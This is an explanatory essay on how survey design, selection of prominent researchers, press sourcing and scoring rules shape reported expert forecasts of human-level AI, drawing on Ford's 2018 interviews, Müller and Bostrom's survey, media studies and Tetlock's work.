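# How asking famous AI researchers biases our picture of expert opinion

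## What an expert's opinion can be evidence of

Expert elicitation means getting judgements from experts, by any method, on questions that data cannot yet settle. Epidemiologists, food-safety agencies and intelligence analysts use it. In artificial intelligence (AI), the recurring question is when machines will match people across the whole range of mental work, which researchers call human-level AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). No measurement can answer that in advance, so the public and policymakers rely on what researchers tell them. Much of what they hear comes from a few well-known people, through interviews, quotations and open letters. Other sources include surveys of hundreds or thousands of less famous researchers, and panels of forecasters with scored records of past predictions.

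Estimates from these sources can differ by decades, partly because the sources are evidence of different things. A small survey from 2018 is a good first example, since its author published most of what a reader needs to analyze it.

### Martin Ford's eighteen guesses

Between February and August 2018, the futurist Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent AI researchers and entrepreneurs for his book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who had kept working on neural networks through the decades when most of the field dismissed the approach. Ford also interviewed Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, and critics of the dominant methods such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. He asked all of them for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance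 of existing.

Five declined despite what Ford calls his "best persuasive efforts". Of the 18 who answered, only two let him print their names. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author then at Google, gave the earliest answer, 2029, and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, gave the latest, 2200. The 18 answers were 2029, 2036, 2038, 2040, 2068 (three people), 2080, 2088, 2098 (two), 2118 (three), 2168 (two), 2188 and 2200.

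Ford gives the mean, 2099, but not the median, which is the middle value when the answers are put in order. With 18 answers, the median is halfway between the ninth (2088) and the tenth (2098), at 2093. The six-year gap hardly matters here, but if Brooks had said 3000 instead of 2200, the mean would have risen to about 2144 and the median would not have changed. A median can also include an answer of "never", which can't be averaged. This is why median aggregation, which takes the median of many people's forecasts as the group's forecast, is popular. It protects against a few wild answers, but it doesn't correct for a group that leans one way as a whole.

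Eight of the 18 answers lie exactly 50, 100 or 150 years after 2018, which suggests that people picked a round number rather than worked out a date. The answers also vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 52 years. Ford pointed out that his group was more pessimistic than most other surveys, whose 50% dates clustered between 2040 and 2050. He wrote that his group was much smaller "but also very elite", and he thought that opinions like theirs deserved significant weight. Whether they do depends on what someone wants to learn from them.

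### Three questions behind one number

A reader could take the figure of 2099 as evidence of what these particular people believed, what the field of AI believed, or what will happen.

The book is strong evidence of what each interviewee believed. The publisher's team transcribed and edited each conversation, and the interviewee could then revise and expand the text. Kurzweil had been giving the same year since 1999, so there is no reason to suspect a slip of the tongue. But a list of dates leaves out much of what the interviewees said. Hinton told Ford that he didn't expect anyone to build a single general-purpose machine like Commander Data from *Star Trek*, and that general reasoning was a long way off. When Ford asked about a system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, Hinton gave it a reasonable probability of arriving in somewhere between 10 and 100 years. LeCun thought AGI might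 take 50 years or 100 and wasn't sure which. Bengio called it useless to name a date "because we have no clue", and would only rule out the next few years.

What the field believed is a separate question, and the answer depends on representativeness, or how closely the opinions of the people asked match those of the whole group. Ford chose his 18 researchers for their prominence, so the usual formula for the standard error doesn't apply. If he had drawn them at random from all AI researchers, the standard error of their mean forecast would be about 12.5 years, and we could say with some confidence that the field's mean lay between roughly 2073 and 2126.

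An expert's own forecast and the same expert's report of what colleagues think are different pieces of evidence, and either can be good when the other is bad. Kurzweil told Ford that the consensus among AI experts was by then 20 to 30 years, or 2038 to 2048, and that he was only slightly more optimistic. That range is close to the cluster Ford found in other surveys, and some 50 years earlier than the median forecast of Ford's own interviewees. Kurzweil's own forecast was the earliest of the group, but his report of the consensus matched the surveys better than the group's pooled forecasts did.

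A representative survey of experts can still be inaccurate, meaning that its forecasts don't match what happens. When Ford asked Russell for a date for AGI, Russell answered with a story from nuclear physics to explain why he thought giving one was futile. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford said that nobody would ever extract energy from atoms, which Russell describes as the consensus view. Leo Szilard read the speech the next morning, was annoyed by it, and came up with the nuclear chain reaction. If Russell is right about the consensus, a survey of every physicist that day would have represented their opinion perfectly and been wrong, while Szilard, who was not a typical physicist, was right.

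How can a whole field be wrong together, when averaging is supposed to cancel mistakes out? Averaging only cancels the mistakes that people make independently. Suppose each expert's guess misses the truth by an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. The average of *n* guesses then has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

If errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging 18 people's answers shrinks the typical error to about 24% of one person's. If ρ = 0.5, it shrinks only to 73%, and asking ten thousand people instead of 18 would bring it down to 71%. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* likewise concludes from research on combining forecasts that advice from highly correlated sources is unlikely to improve accuracy. Nobody knows ρ for AI researchers' guesses about AGI, but they read the same papers and watch the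 same demonstrations, so it is surely well above zero, and a bigger sample does very little to correct for that.

Kurzweil's account of earlier polls supports the same conclusion. He recalled that after he published the 2029 prediction in 1999, a show of hands at a Stanford conference of AI experts favoured hundreds of years, and about a quarter said never. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, the consensus was about 50 years. Each poll may have accurately captured opinion in the room, but they can hardly both have been good forecasts.

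None of this is a reason to prefer dissenters. Nobody could have known on 11 September that Szilard was the one to listen to. The two people Ford named alongside their guesses were both far from the middle of his group, in opposite directions. If they meant the same thing by AGI, at least one of them was badly wrong.

### Where bias gets in

Between the opinions in a field and a number in a headline come several steps, and each can push the number one way.

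A proper survey starts from a sampling frame, the list of people from which the surveyor draws, such as everyone who published at certain conferences in a certain year. Ford had no such list. He picked the people he judged most prominent, admitted that this was subjective, and added that almost anyone who knew the field well would name much the same people. He is probably right, but agreement about who is famous doesn't show that famous researchers hold the same views as the rest of the field.

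Selection bias is error that arises when people's opinions affect their chance of being asked or heard. Ford's introduction describes a deliberate case. He interviewed the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a bestseller on the dangers of superintelligent machines, to make sure that this concern got adequate coverage. That is a sensible editorial choice for a book of conversations, but choosing respondents this way for a poll about AI risk would guarantee that one view was represented.

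Selection can also skew a sample without anyone intending it. Nineteen of Ford's 23 interviewees worked in the United States, and in the 2016 survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), North American researchers gave much later dates than Asian ones, so geography alone may have made his average later. A poll taken the same year as Ford's interviews, at a Prague conference devoted to human-level AI, gave earlier dates. Nearly 40% of respondents expected AGI within five to ten years, according to Future Timeline's *Human-level artificial intelligence could be achieved "within five to ten years"* (2018).

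Some of the people chosen also don't answer, which causes error, called non-response bias, if their opinions differ from those of the people who do. Ford got answers from 18 of the 23 people he asked (78%), which is very high by ordinary standards. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which covered researchers who had published at leading AI venues, had a response rate of 15%, according to AI Impacts, the research group that runs it. But in a group as small as Ford's, five missing answers can change the median considerably. The median for all 23 would be 2068 if the five who didn't answer all privately believed in dates no later than that, and 2118 if they all believed in 2118 or later. Non-response alone therefore leaves a 50-year range, even if the 23 were the right people to ask.

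The people who refused may also have differed from those who answered. Ford doesn't name the five, but Bengio objected in print that nobody has any idea, and if people who think so drop out, the remaining answers make the group look surer than it was. Such differences are easier to see in other polls. One part of Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* polled the 88 participants of a conference held more than a year earlier. About 15 of them had come for a workshop on philosophy and the web, and a number of these people, who presumably had less to say about AI, didn't respond.

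Incentives can also affect whether experts put their names to a forecast. Ford told The Verge that interviewees with short time frames were probably worried about being held to them, which may help explain why 16 of the 18 stayed anonymous.

An expert's answer can also depend on how the interviewer asks. Ford's question, at least as printed, changed from one interview to the next. He asked Brooks for a timeframe with a 50% chance and Bengio for a best guess. He asked Russell for a prediction, and then whether AGI would come in his lifetime. Russell replied that "when pressed" he will sometimes say he expects it in his children's lifetime, and admitted that this was a hedge, since life-extension technology might lengthen that lifetime. Some of these variations may have produced framing effects, in which wording that should make no difference changes the answer.

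Hinton's change of answer was different, because it is reasonable to give different dates for Commander Data and a machine that can keep up a two-hour conversation. The book's glossary doesn't settle which of these counts as AGI. It defines AGI as "a true thinking machine" and gives HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and C-3PO from *Star Wars* as examples. Brooks told Ford that an AGI would need a human's full awareness of the world, including a sense of one day following another. Kurzweil talked mostly about understanding language well enough to pass the Turing test. Some of the 171 years between their dates may reflect a disagreement about what "AGI" means.

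*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports answers to a more precise question. Its respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That definition is debatable, but all respondents were given the same one. In its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, the European Food Safety Authority, whose scientists routinely use expert judgement, requires a well-defined question for every method of elicitation, formal or informal.

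Finally, summaries can lose the context of what experts said. Hinton complained to Ford that a 2017 interview had made people think he wanted to throw out backpropagation, the learning algorithm on which deep learning depends. He said he had been talking about whether the brain uses it, and the report had lost that context. Ford's survey was also simplified as it was reported. The Verge's headline was "This is when AI's top researchers think artificial general intelligence will be achieved", and the higher-education association UPCEA (2018) passed it on to its own readers. The article itself did explain that 18 people had answered and that two had gone on the record. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) opened with Kurzweil and Brooks, the two ends of the range. Ford wrote in his magazine article *When Will Science Achieve AI* that "a number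 of participants" thought AGI might arrive within 20 years, but the published list shows only three.

### Scoring a forecast

Representativeness can be checked, at least in principle, by asking more of the field. Accuracy needs outcomes, and a rule for comparing them with what people predicted. The rule that forecasters use most goes back to the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, set out to find a score that would not tempt a forecaster to say anything other than what he believed. For a yes-or-no event, the modern version of the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

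- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

The Brier score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores. Brier's original formula added up the errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2. *Brier Score*, a guide to the forecast-checking software package scores, uses a version that counts only one of these errors and runs from 0 to 1.

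The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. The proof is short. Someone who believes that an event has probability *p*, but announces *q*, expects a score of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

Only the last term depends on the announced probability, and it is zero when *q* = *p*. A forecaster who privately believes 70% and says 70% expects a score of 0.21. Saying 100% to sound decisive worsens the expected score to 0.30, whereas an interview has no built-in penalty for overstating confidence.

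Calibration is a narrower idea. It means how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. Brier included a set of 85 real rain forecasts that were badly calibrated. When the forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained half the time.

Good calibration isn't enough either. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but scored 0.42 on the original scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts, which were fairly good at separating wet periods from dry ones, scored 0.19.

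Ford's survey does poorly under this kind of test because of the question Ford asked, not because of the people who answered it. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so Kurzweil and Brooks will get the same score if each is judged at the year he gave a 50% chance. Telling them apart would require the probability each gave to the same date, say 2040, but Ford collected only one date from each person. In the 2016 survey, each respondent gave probabilities for several future years. The averaged answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine. Ford's list has no counterpart to the 10% figure, which would probably matter more to a reader who wants to prepare for an early arrival.

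It can also be hard to decide whether a predicted event has happened. Kurzweil's date of 2029 is now close, and computer scientists still have no agreed test for AGI. Fortune (2026) reported in March that some of them avoided the term because they considered it undefined and unmeasurable, and that researchers at Google DeepMind had just proposed a new framework for measuring progress towards AGI. People may therefore disagree in 2029 about whether Kurzweil was right, even if they know exactly what the machines can do.

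## How the choice of people shifts the answer

Some people go into AI research, and a few of them become well known. Journalists, authors and organisers approach some of these well-known researchers, and some agree to speak. If opinions affected none of these steps, the views of those who speak would differ from the field's only by chance. When opinions do play a part, a short formula gives the size of the bias.

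### The arithmetic of selection

Let *y* stand for a researcher's opinion, which could be a year for human-level AI, or 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let *p* be that researcher's chance of getting a hearing. The field's average opinion is E(*y*), where E means the average over everyone in the field. Among the people whom the public hears, each person counts in proportion to *p*, so their average is E(*py*) / E(*p*). Subtracting the field's average gives

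mean among those heard − mean of the field = Cov(*p*, *y*) / E(*p*)

where the covariance, Cov(*p*, *y*), is E(*py*) − E(*p*)E(*y*). It is positive if people with high values of *y* get more than their share of attention, negative if they get less, and zero if attention is unrelated to opinion.

Suppose that 20% of a field hold a certain view, and that reporters quote each of them three times as often as they quote anyone else. In a field of 100 people, the 20 holders supply 60 quotations for every 80 from the others, so the view makes up 60/140, or 43%, of quotations. With *p* set to 3 for holders and 1 for everyone else (only the ratio matters), E(*p*) is 1.4 and the covariance is 0.6 − 1.4 × 0.2 = 0.32. The formula then gives 0.32/1.4, or 0.23, which is the gap between 20% and 43%. Even if every quotation were accurate, a newspaper reader would think that nearly half the field held the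 view.

A three-to-one preference for one view can build up from smaller preferences that an editor is less likely to notice, because the chances multiply. If holders of the view are 1.44 times as likely as others to become prominent, 1.44 times as likely to get a call once they are prominent, and 1.44 times as likely to say yes, the combined ratio is about three. These steps can also favor opposite views, in which case their effects partly cancel out.

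By the same formula, relying on a few people is riskier than running a survey that most people ignore. The bias equals the correlation between *p* and *y*, times the standard deviation of opinion, times the standard deviation of *p* divided by its mean. That last ratio measures how unequal people's chances of being heard are. In a survey that a fifth of the field answers, it is 2, so a correlation of 0.01 moves the average by only 2% of the standard deviation of opinion. But if reporters only call the same 20 people out of 20,000, the ratio is about 32, and the same correlation moves the average by almost a third of a standard deviation. With opinions as spread out as those of Martin Ford's interviewees, that would be about 16 years. Luck alone could easily produce a correlation of 0.01 in a group that small, so a short list of regular contacts can mislead even if nobody's opinion affects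 who is on it.

### Who goes into AI research

If people who expect fast progress are more likely to become AI researchers, even a survey that represents AI researchers well will tend to produce earlier forecasts than a survey of equally well-informed people who chose other careers. This matters to anyone using the survey to predict what will happen.

AI Impacts argued in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that asking AI researchers skews forecasts toward early dates. People's expectations about AI depend partly on what they know about it and partly on other things, such as their general optimism and their reading of technological history. People who already expect AI early are presumably more likely to join the field. They should be even more likely to work directly on AGI, since few people would devote a career to something they thought was centuries away.

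AI Impacts used public predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. The median AGI researcher gave a date about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI, who gave an earlier date than people outside AI. The samples are tiny, with the statements made since 2000 coming from 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, six futurists and six others. AI Impacts also noticed that surveys most often targeted the groups that gave the earliest dates. About 80% of the surveys it had recorded targeted AI or AGI researchers, and around half of those targeted AGI researchers specifically.

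AI Impacts raised the objection that AGI researchers might give earlier dates because they know more. It still treated the gaps between groups as a probable upper limit on the selection bias, reasoning that most other explanations, such as wishful thinking, would also make insiders' dates earlier. But it conceded that expertise could make dates earlier or later, which weakens the upper limit. If studying AI moves people's forecasts ten years later and selection moves the group's forecasts 30 years earlier, the visible gap is only 20 years even though the selection bias is 30. Selection for optimism also doesn't prove that the forecasts are too early, since insiders and outsiders may all have underestimated the pace of progress.

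*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* allows a cleaner comparison, because Müller and Bostrom put the same questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013. Two groups had attended conferences, one on the philosophy and theory of AI and the other on AGI. The third consisted of members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which only admits published researchers. The fourth was the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, taken from a Microsoft database. Müller and Bostrom asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, a lower bar than the HLMI of later surveys. The dates below are medians.

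| Group | Answers | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

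As AI Impacts would expect, the AGI group gave the earliest 50% date, but it was earlier by eight to ten years rather than two decades. The groups' 10% dates hardly differed. The AGI group stood out more on what would happen afterwards. Its median estimate was a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years of reaching this level, compared with 50% to 60% in the other groups. Its members put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24% on average, compared with 8% among the most-cited authors and 6% in the Greek association. The vast majority of the AGI group did technical work, so this wasn't simply a split between people who build AI and people who theorise about it.

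### Who becomes prominent

The most-cited authors and the Greek association are useful to compare because the first group is famous within the field and the second mostly isn't. Their median 50% dates were identical. They gave the same 5% chance of machines greatly surpassing humans within two years, and nearly the same chance (50% and 55%) within 30. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed by two percentage points. The most-cited authors were somewhat less likely to expect an extremely good outcome (20% against 31%) and more likely to expect a merely good one (40% against 30%).

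Fame made little difference here, although a comparison of 26 and 29 answers could only have detected a large one. The Greek group also had a response rate of 10%, and the most-cited authors were older and more likely to be American, so these other differences could have cancelled out an effect of fame.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* provides a better test. It reports a 2016 survey with 352 respondents who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and uses a regression to test which characteristics went with earlier or later dates for HLMI. Neither citations nor seniority, measured in years since the start of the PhD, predicted the dates. Researchers one standard deviation above the average in (the logarithm of) citations gave waiting times about 10% shorter, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 30% shorter to 17% longer. For seniority, the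 estimate was about 10% longer, with a similarly wide interval. Famous researchers may still differ somewhat from others, but these results rule out the idea that, as a group, they expected HLMI in half the time, or twice the time, that others did.

Where respondents took their first degree made much more difference. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years for graduates of Asian universities and within 74 years for graduates of North American ones. The gap was slightly larger between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years). After controlling for citations, seniority, gender and question wording, the North American graduates still predicted a wait nearly three times as long as the Asian graduates did. Many of the Asian graduates were working or studying elsewhere by the time of the survey, so where people live doesn't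 explain the difference.

Nobody has a good explanation for the gap between North Americans and Asians, and its size depended heavily on the question. The two groups were less than half a year apart on when machines could drive a truck as well as a human, about ten years apart on surgery, and 64 years apart on the automation of every occupation. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed a similar group in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). In a model that included only personal characteristics, people with first degrees from Asia again predicted shorter waiting times, by 49%. When they added features of the survey to the model, the only significant predictor was the wording of the question, not region.

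If the 2016 gap is real, a reporter who calls only famous researchers may be just slightly off on this question, while one who calls only Americans could be off by a decade or more. Suppose half of a field is North American and expects to wait 74 years on average, and the other half is Asian and expects to wait 30. The average for the whole field is 52 years. If four out of five researchers quoted in the press are North American, the average of the quoted forecasts is about 65 years.

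Citations measure fame among researchers, but many people the public considers AI experts have few citations. Newspapers judge prominence by their own criteria.

### Whom journalists call

Research on how journalists choose experts gives some reason to expect bias. *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues, 2026) reviews work in which journalists value experts largely for being reliable, prominent, attractive and concise when they speak. These traits need not be linked to any particular opinion. But the same literature describes "opportune witnesses", whom journalists pick because they support the point of the article. When journalists choose experts this way, the covariance in the formula can't be zero.

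Lüders and colleagues then counted who spoke about ChatGPT and similar systems in ten German newspapers and magazines from November 2022 to April 2024. Starting from 905 articles, they found 1,247 appearances by people who made a statement about the technology. Scientists and people from companies each accounted for 30% of these, and politicians for 12%. Some of the scientists worked in research that depended on companies, such as corporate AI labs, and counting them as business raises its share to 34% and lowers science's to 25.5%. Among the people the researchers classed as having real expertise, 41% were practical developers, mostly at AI or software firms, and 20% were experts on how the technology works. These last two figures are less certain because the two people doing the classifying didn't always agree.

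Two Spanish newspapers relied more heavily on sources from business. *¿Quién puede hablar sobre inteligencia artificial?* (Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández, 2026) analysed 311 articles with AI in the headline, published on the websites of El País and El Mundo in the first half of 2025. Of the 529 people used as sources, 49% came from business or the professions, 31% from universities and research, and 13% from government. Women made up 27% of sources overall and 19% in articles strictly about technology. Earlier research cited in the paper attributes this partly to journalists going back to contacts they already have.

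The share was higher still at the New York Times. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of its AI articles from January to March 2024 worked in commercial technology. Barakat doesn't give the sample size. The sample also included news such as the dismissal of a lawsuit by X, Elon Musk's social network, and company people quoted in such stories may be speaking as participants rather than as experts on AI. Barakat also noticed that the Times tended to call industry insiders simply "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

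These percentages aren't strictly comparable because each team defined its categories differently, but companies supplied at least as many voices as universities in all three countries. The pattern also predates ChatGPT. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* found that nearly 60% of articles in six British outlets over eight months were about new products, announcements and initiatives from industry.

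The share of coverage that goes to a few stars depends on who is counted. The media-monitoring firm Carma collected 12,000 articles in 2025. In its summary, *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, Sam Altman of OpenAI got 33% of the coverage and Musk got 27%. These are shares of the coverage of AI leaders, not of all AI news, and everyone on the list is a chief executive. The count for the German newspapers included every quoted person. Musk and Altman were again at the top, with 33 and 32 appearances, but that was only 2.6% each. Of the people quoted, 83% appeared once, and the remaining 145 supplied 43% of all appearances.

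The international press in English was probably more concentrated. *Four biases that leave under-represented groups out of GenAI-assisted journalism* cites an analysis of 2023 news by the consultancy AKAS, which found that the press quoted five men (Musk, Altman, Geoffrey Hinton, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI) eight times as often as all 42 women on Time's list of the 100 most influential people in AI. Of the five, only Hinton had made a career in research.

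All of these studies measure how unequal people's chances of being heard are. Working out the bias would also require the opinions of people who were quoted and people who weren't, on the same question, and none of the studies collected those. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three large American dailies, comes closest. Articles had a more positive tone when only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools, which suggests that quoting more company people makes AI products look better. The overall tone was cautious, however, so these journalists seem to have put the sales talk in context much of the time. The study also doesn't show whether quoting more company people makes human-level AI look closer, since they could give earlier dates for it than academics do without being any more positive about the products on sale.

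### Who agrees to speak

Differences in who answers a survey can also shift its result, as Müller and Bostrom's response rates show. AGI conference participants were 20% of the people invited, but they were almost three times as likely as the others to answer and so made up 42% of the answers, almost exactly as in the invented example above. (A few people belonged to more than one group and counted in each.) The pooled median was 2040, the same as the AGI group's own median, although the median of every other group was 2048 or later. The survey's best-remembered figure therefore largely reflects the opinion of one enthusiastic community. Müller and Bostrom suggest that this community was more willing to answer because its members had just attended conferences the two had organised or hosted and knew who was asking, whereas the Greek researchers got the request through a mailing list from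 people most of them had probably never heard of.

Weighting each group by the number of people invited moves the pooled *mean* for a 50% chance from 2081 to about 2087, which gives some idea of how much uneven response rates distorted the result. This assumes that the people who didn't answer thought like the members of their own group who did, which is a strong assumption for the Greek association, where nine in ten didn't answer.

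The researchers who decline surveys are often the prominent ones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* compared its respondents with a random sample of researchers who had ignored the invitation. The nonrespondents averaged 4,528 citations and 11.1 years in the field, while the respondents averaged 2,741 citations and 8.6 years. Because citation counts were barely related to the dates researchers predicted, adjusting for this difference would bring the survey's 45-year forecast forward by only about a year. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues also found that respondents had a lower h-index, a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often others cite it, and were more likely to work at universities. So surveys tend to include too few famous researchers and too few people from industry, while newspapers probably quote too many of both. When a survey and the press disagree,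 some of the difference may come from who is included in each.

Newspaper op-eds depend even more on who volunteers. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) collected 74 opinion pieces about AI published in leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Eleven were mainly about long-term risk, meaning hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence. Another 31 were mainly about risks in the present or near future, and 32 weren't mainly about risk. Computer scientists contributed to 15 pieces, none of them mainly about long-term risk. Four of the long-term pieces came from mathematics, all by the same person.

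A reader can't conclude from these pages that Swedish computer scientists saw no long-term danger or that mathematicians were worried. One mathematician can't represent the whole discipline, and an op-ed shows what its author most wanted to argue in public, not everything the author believes. In the 2016 survey, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Someone with that opinion might still prefer to write about biased facial recognition, and would then be counted as concerned with short-term risk.

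Open letters are the extreme case. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a letter asking AI labs to pause the training of their largest models for six months. People who disagreed with it had no reason to sign, so *p* was close to zero for them, and support among the signatories was near 100% regardless of what the field thought. The same is true of the reply by Timnit Gebru and colleagues at the DAIR Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, that called for attention to present harms instead. The number of researchers who sign a letter is a minimum for the number willing to back its demand in public. Estimating their share of the field would require knowing how many saw the letter and decided not to sign.

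### How many independent voices there are

Even with no bias at all, 20 quoted experts may carry much less information than 20 separate opinions would. The formula for averaging correlated guesses, σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*, leads to a convenient way of expressing this. An average of *m* independent guesses has an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of voices:

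effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Twenty voices with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent voices. Adding more voices at that correlation can never raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case. Five people from separate circles, with a correlation of 0.1, would be worth about 3.6 independent voices, so they would tell us more than the 20.

In the example where a view makes up 43% of quoted voices on average, 20 independent voices would typically land within about 11 percentage points of that figure. With a correlation of 0.5 between voices, the typical error is 36 points, so two sets of 20 experts from the same field might seem almost unanimous in opposite directions. A larger effective number of independent voices would reduce this scatter, but the figures would still centre on 43% rather than the true 20%.

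When the same person appears repeatedly, the correlation is 1. Musk's 33 appearances in the German press represent one person's opinion, as do the four articles by the Swedish mathematician. In a small country, the people who write about AI can be a very close-knit group. One of the Swedish study's authors had co-written two of the op-eds in it and let colleagues classify them.

The right value of ρ between different people depends on what one is trying to learn. If the aim is to find out what the field believes, ρ measures how much the people quoted resemble one another compared with the rest of the field. Müller and Bostrom's data suggest that this resemblance can be weak for dates. Their four groups' mean dates for a 50% chance were at most 25 years apart, while the answers within each group had standard deviations of 110 to 200 years. A few extremely late dates account for much of that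 spread, and close collaborators may be more alike than people who attended the same conference. Still, knowing someone's community told you very little about their answer to this question, and a correlation of 0.5 within a community would be far too high.

If we want to predict what will happen, ρ measures the mistakes experts share, as in the Rutherford story. Disagreement among experts doesn't show that ρ is low. Researchers whose predicted dates span two centuries may all rely on the same wrong assumption, for example about how much progress will come from bigger computers. Their answers would then be scattered around a wrong date.

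## Whether fame is a sign of good judgement

Famous researchers could be unrepresentative of their field and still be the best people to ask about the future, if whatever made them famous also made them good at forecasting.

### What people become famous for

People in AI become famous mostly through past research, founding or running a company, or explaining the subject well. Geoffrey Hinton's fame began with research. After decades of work on neural networks, he and two students built AlexNet in 2012, which broke previous records in image recognition (National Academies, *Geoffrey Hinton*, 2026). He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for foundational work behind modern machine learning (Callaway, *Geoffrey Hinton*, 2026), and such prizes are not awarded for forecasts.

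Research success should still help with some forecasts, since someone who has trained many networks probably has a good sense of which methods will keep improving. Running a company gives access to unreleased work but mostly tests other abilities, such as raising money and hiring. Explaining a forecast well makes it easier to follow, but no more likely to be right.

How much expertise helps also depends on the task. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) draws on research that found experts do well when problems repeat, break into parts and bring quick feedback, and badly when a problem is unique and feedback comes late or never. An AI researcher may learn within days whether an experiment worked, but nobody has ever had feedback on a predicted date for human-level AI. A researcher can therefore be excellent at judging experiments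 but only ordinary at predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

### Scoring the pundits

Tetlock (2005), in *Expert Political Judgment*, reported the best-known test of prominent forecasters. Over some 20 years, he asked experts to give probabilities for political and economic outcomes and checked what happened. Begley, in *Why pundits get things wrong*, gives the totals as 284 people and 82,361 predictions. The experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years' experience, according to Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*. They beat Berkeley undergraduates, but barely beat a rule that gave each of three outcomes a one-third chance. Neither years of experience nor working on their own specialty made them noticeably more accurate.

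Begley reports that the more the media celebrated a pundit, the worse that pundit's forecasts were. In *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand quotes a narrower claim from the book, that experts in demand were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues.

The correlations behind this are modest. Experts who weighed arguments on both sides were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less prominent (0.28). A correlation of 0.28 means this thinking style accounted for about 8% of the variation in prominence, so many famous experts must have weighed both sides. Tetlock also believed cause ran in both directions. Overconfident people may be more quotable, and they may also seek more attention.

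*The problem with punditry*, Tetlock's newspaper summary of the project, describes how badly two groups of bold forecasters did. "Boomsters" gave rosy ten-year scenarios a 65% chance, and 15% of them came true. "Doomsters" gave bleak ones a 70% chance, and 12% came true. If each group had given exactly these probabilities every time, their Brier scores would have been about 0.38 and 0.44, whereas saying 50% to everything would have scored a better 0.25. Tetlock sorted the forecasters by outlook, not fame, so the figures don't measure how much worse famous experts were.

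The economist Bryan Caplan, who admired the project, objected in Bet On It's *Tackling Tetlock* that Tetlock had left out the easy questions, on which experts agree. A test with only hard questions will make expertise look less useful than it is. I think this is a good objection to the claim that experts know little more than anyone else, but it weakens the finding about fame much less, because the famous and obscure experts answered the same kind of questions.

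### Status among colleagues

Colleagues might be better than the media at choosing experts. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested colleagues' judgement in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, quarantine and frog ecology. The participants introduced themselves, then privately rated from 0 to 10 how well each person, including themselves, would do in a test. They then answered five to ten factual questions in their area, discussed the answers as a group, and answered again.

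People largely agreed about who the experts were. Their ratings of themselves closely matched the ratings others gave them (a correlation of 0.85), even in workshops where most participants knew each other only from a one-minute introduction. But the ratings were poor predictors of accuracy. Their correlation with the size of people's errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, where a negative number means that people with higher ratings made smaller errors. None of the 12 correlations was statistically significant.

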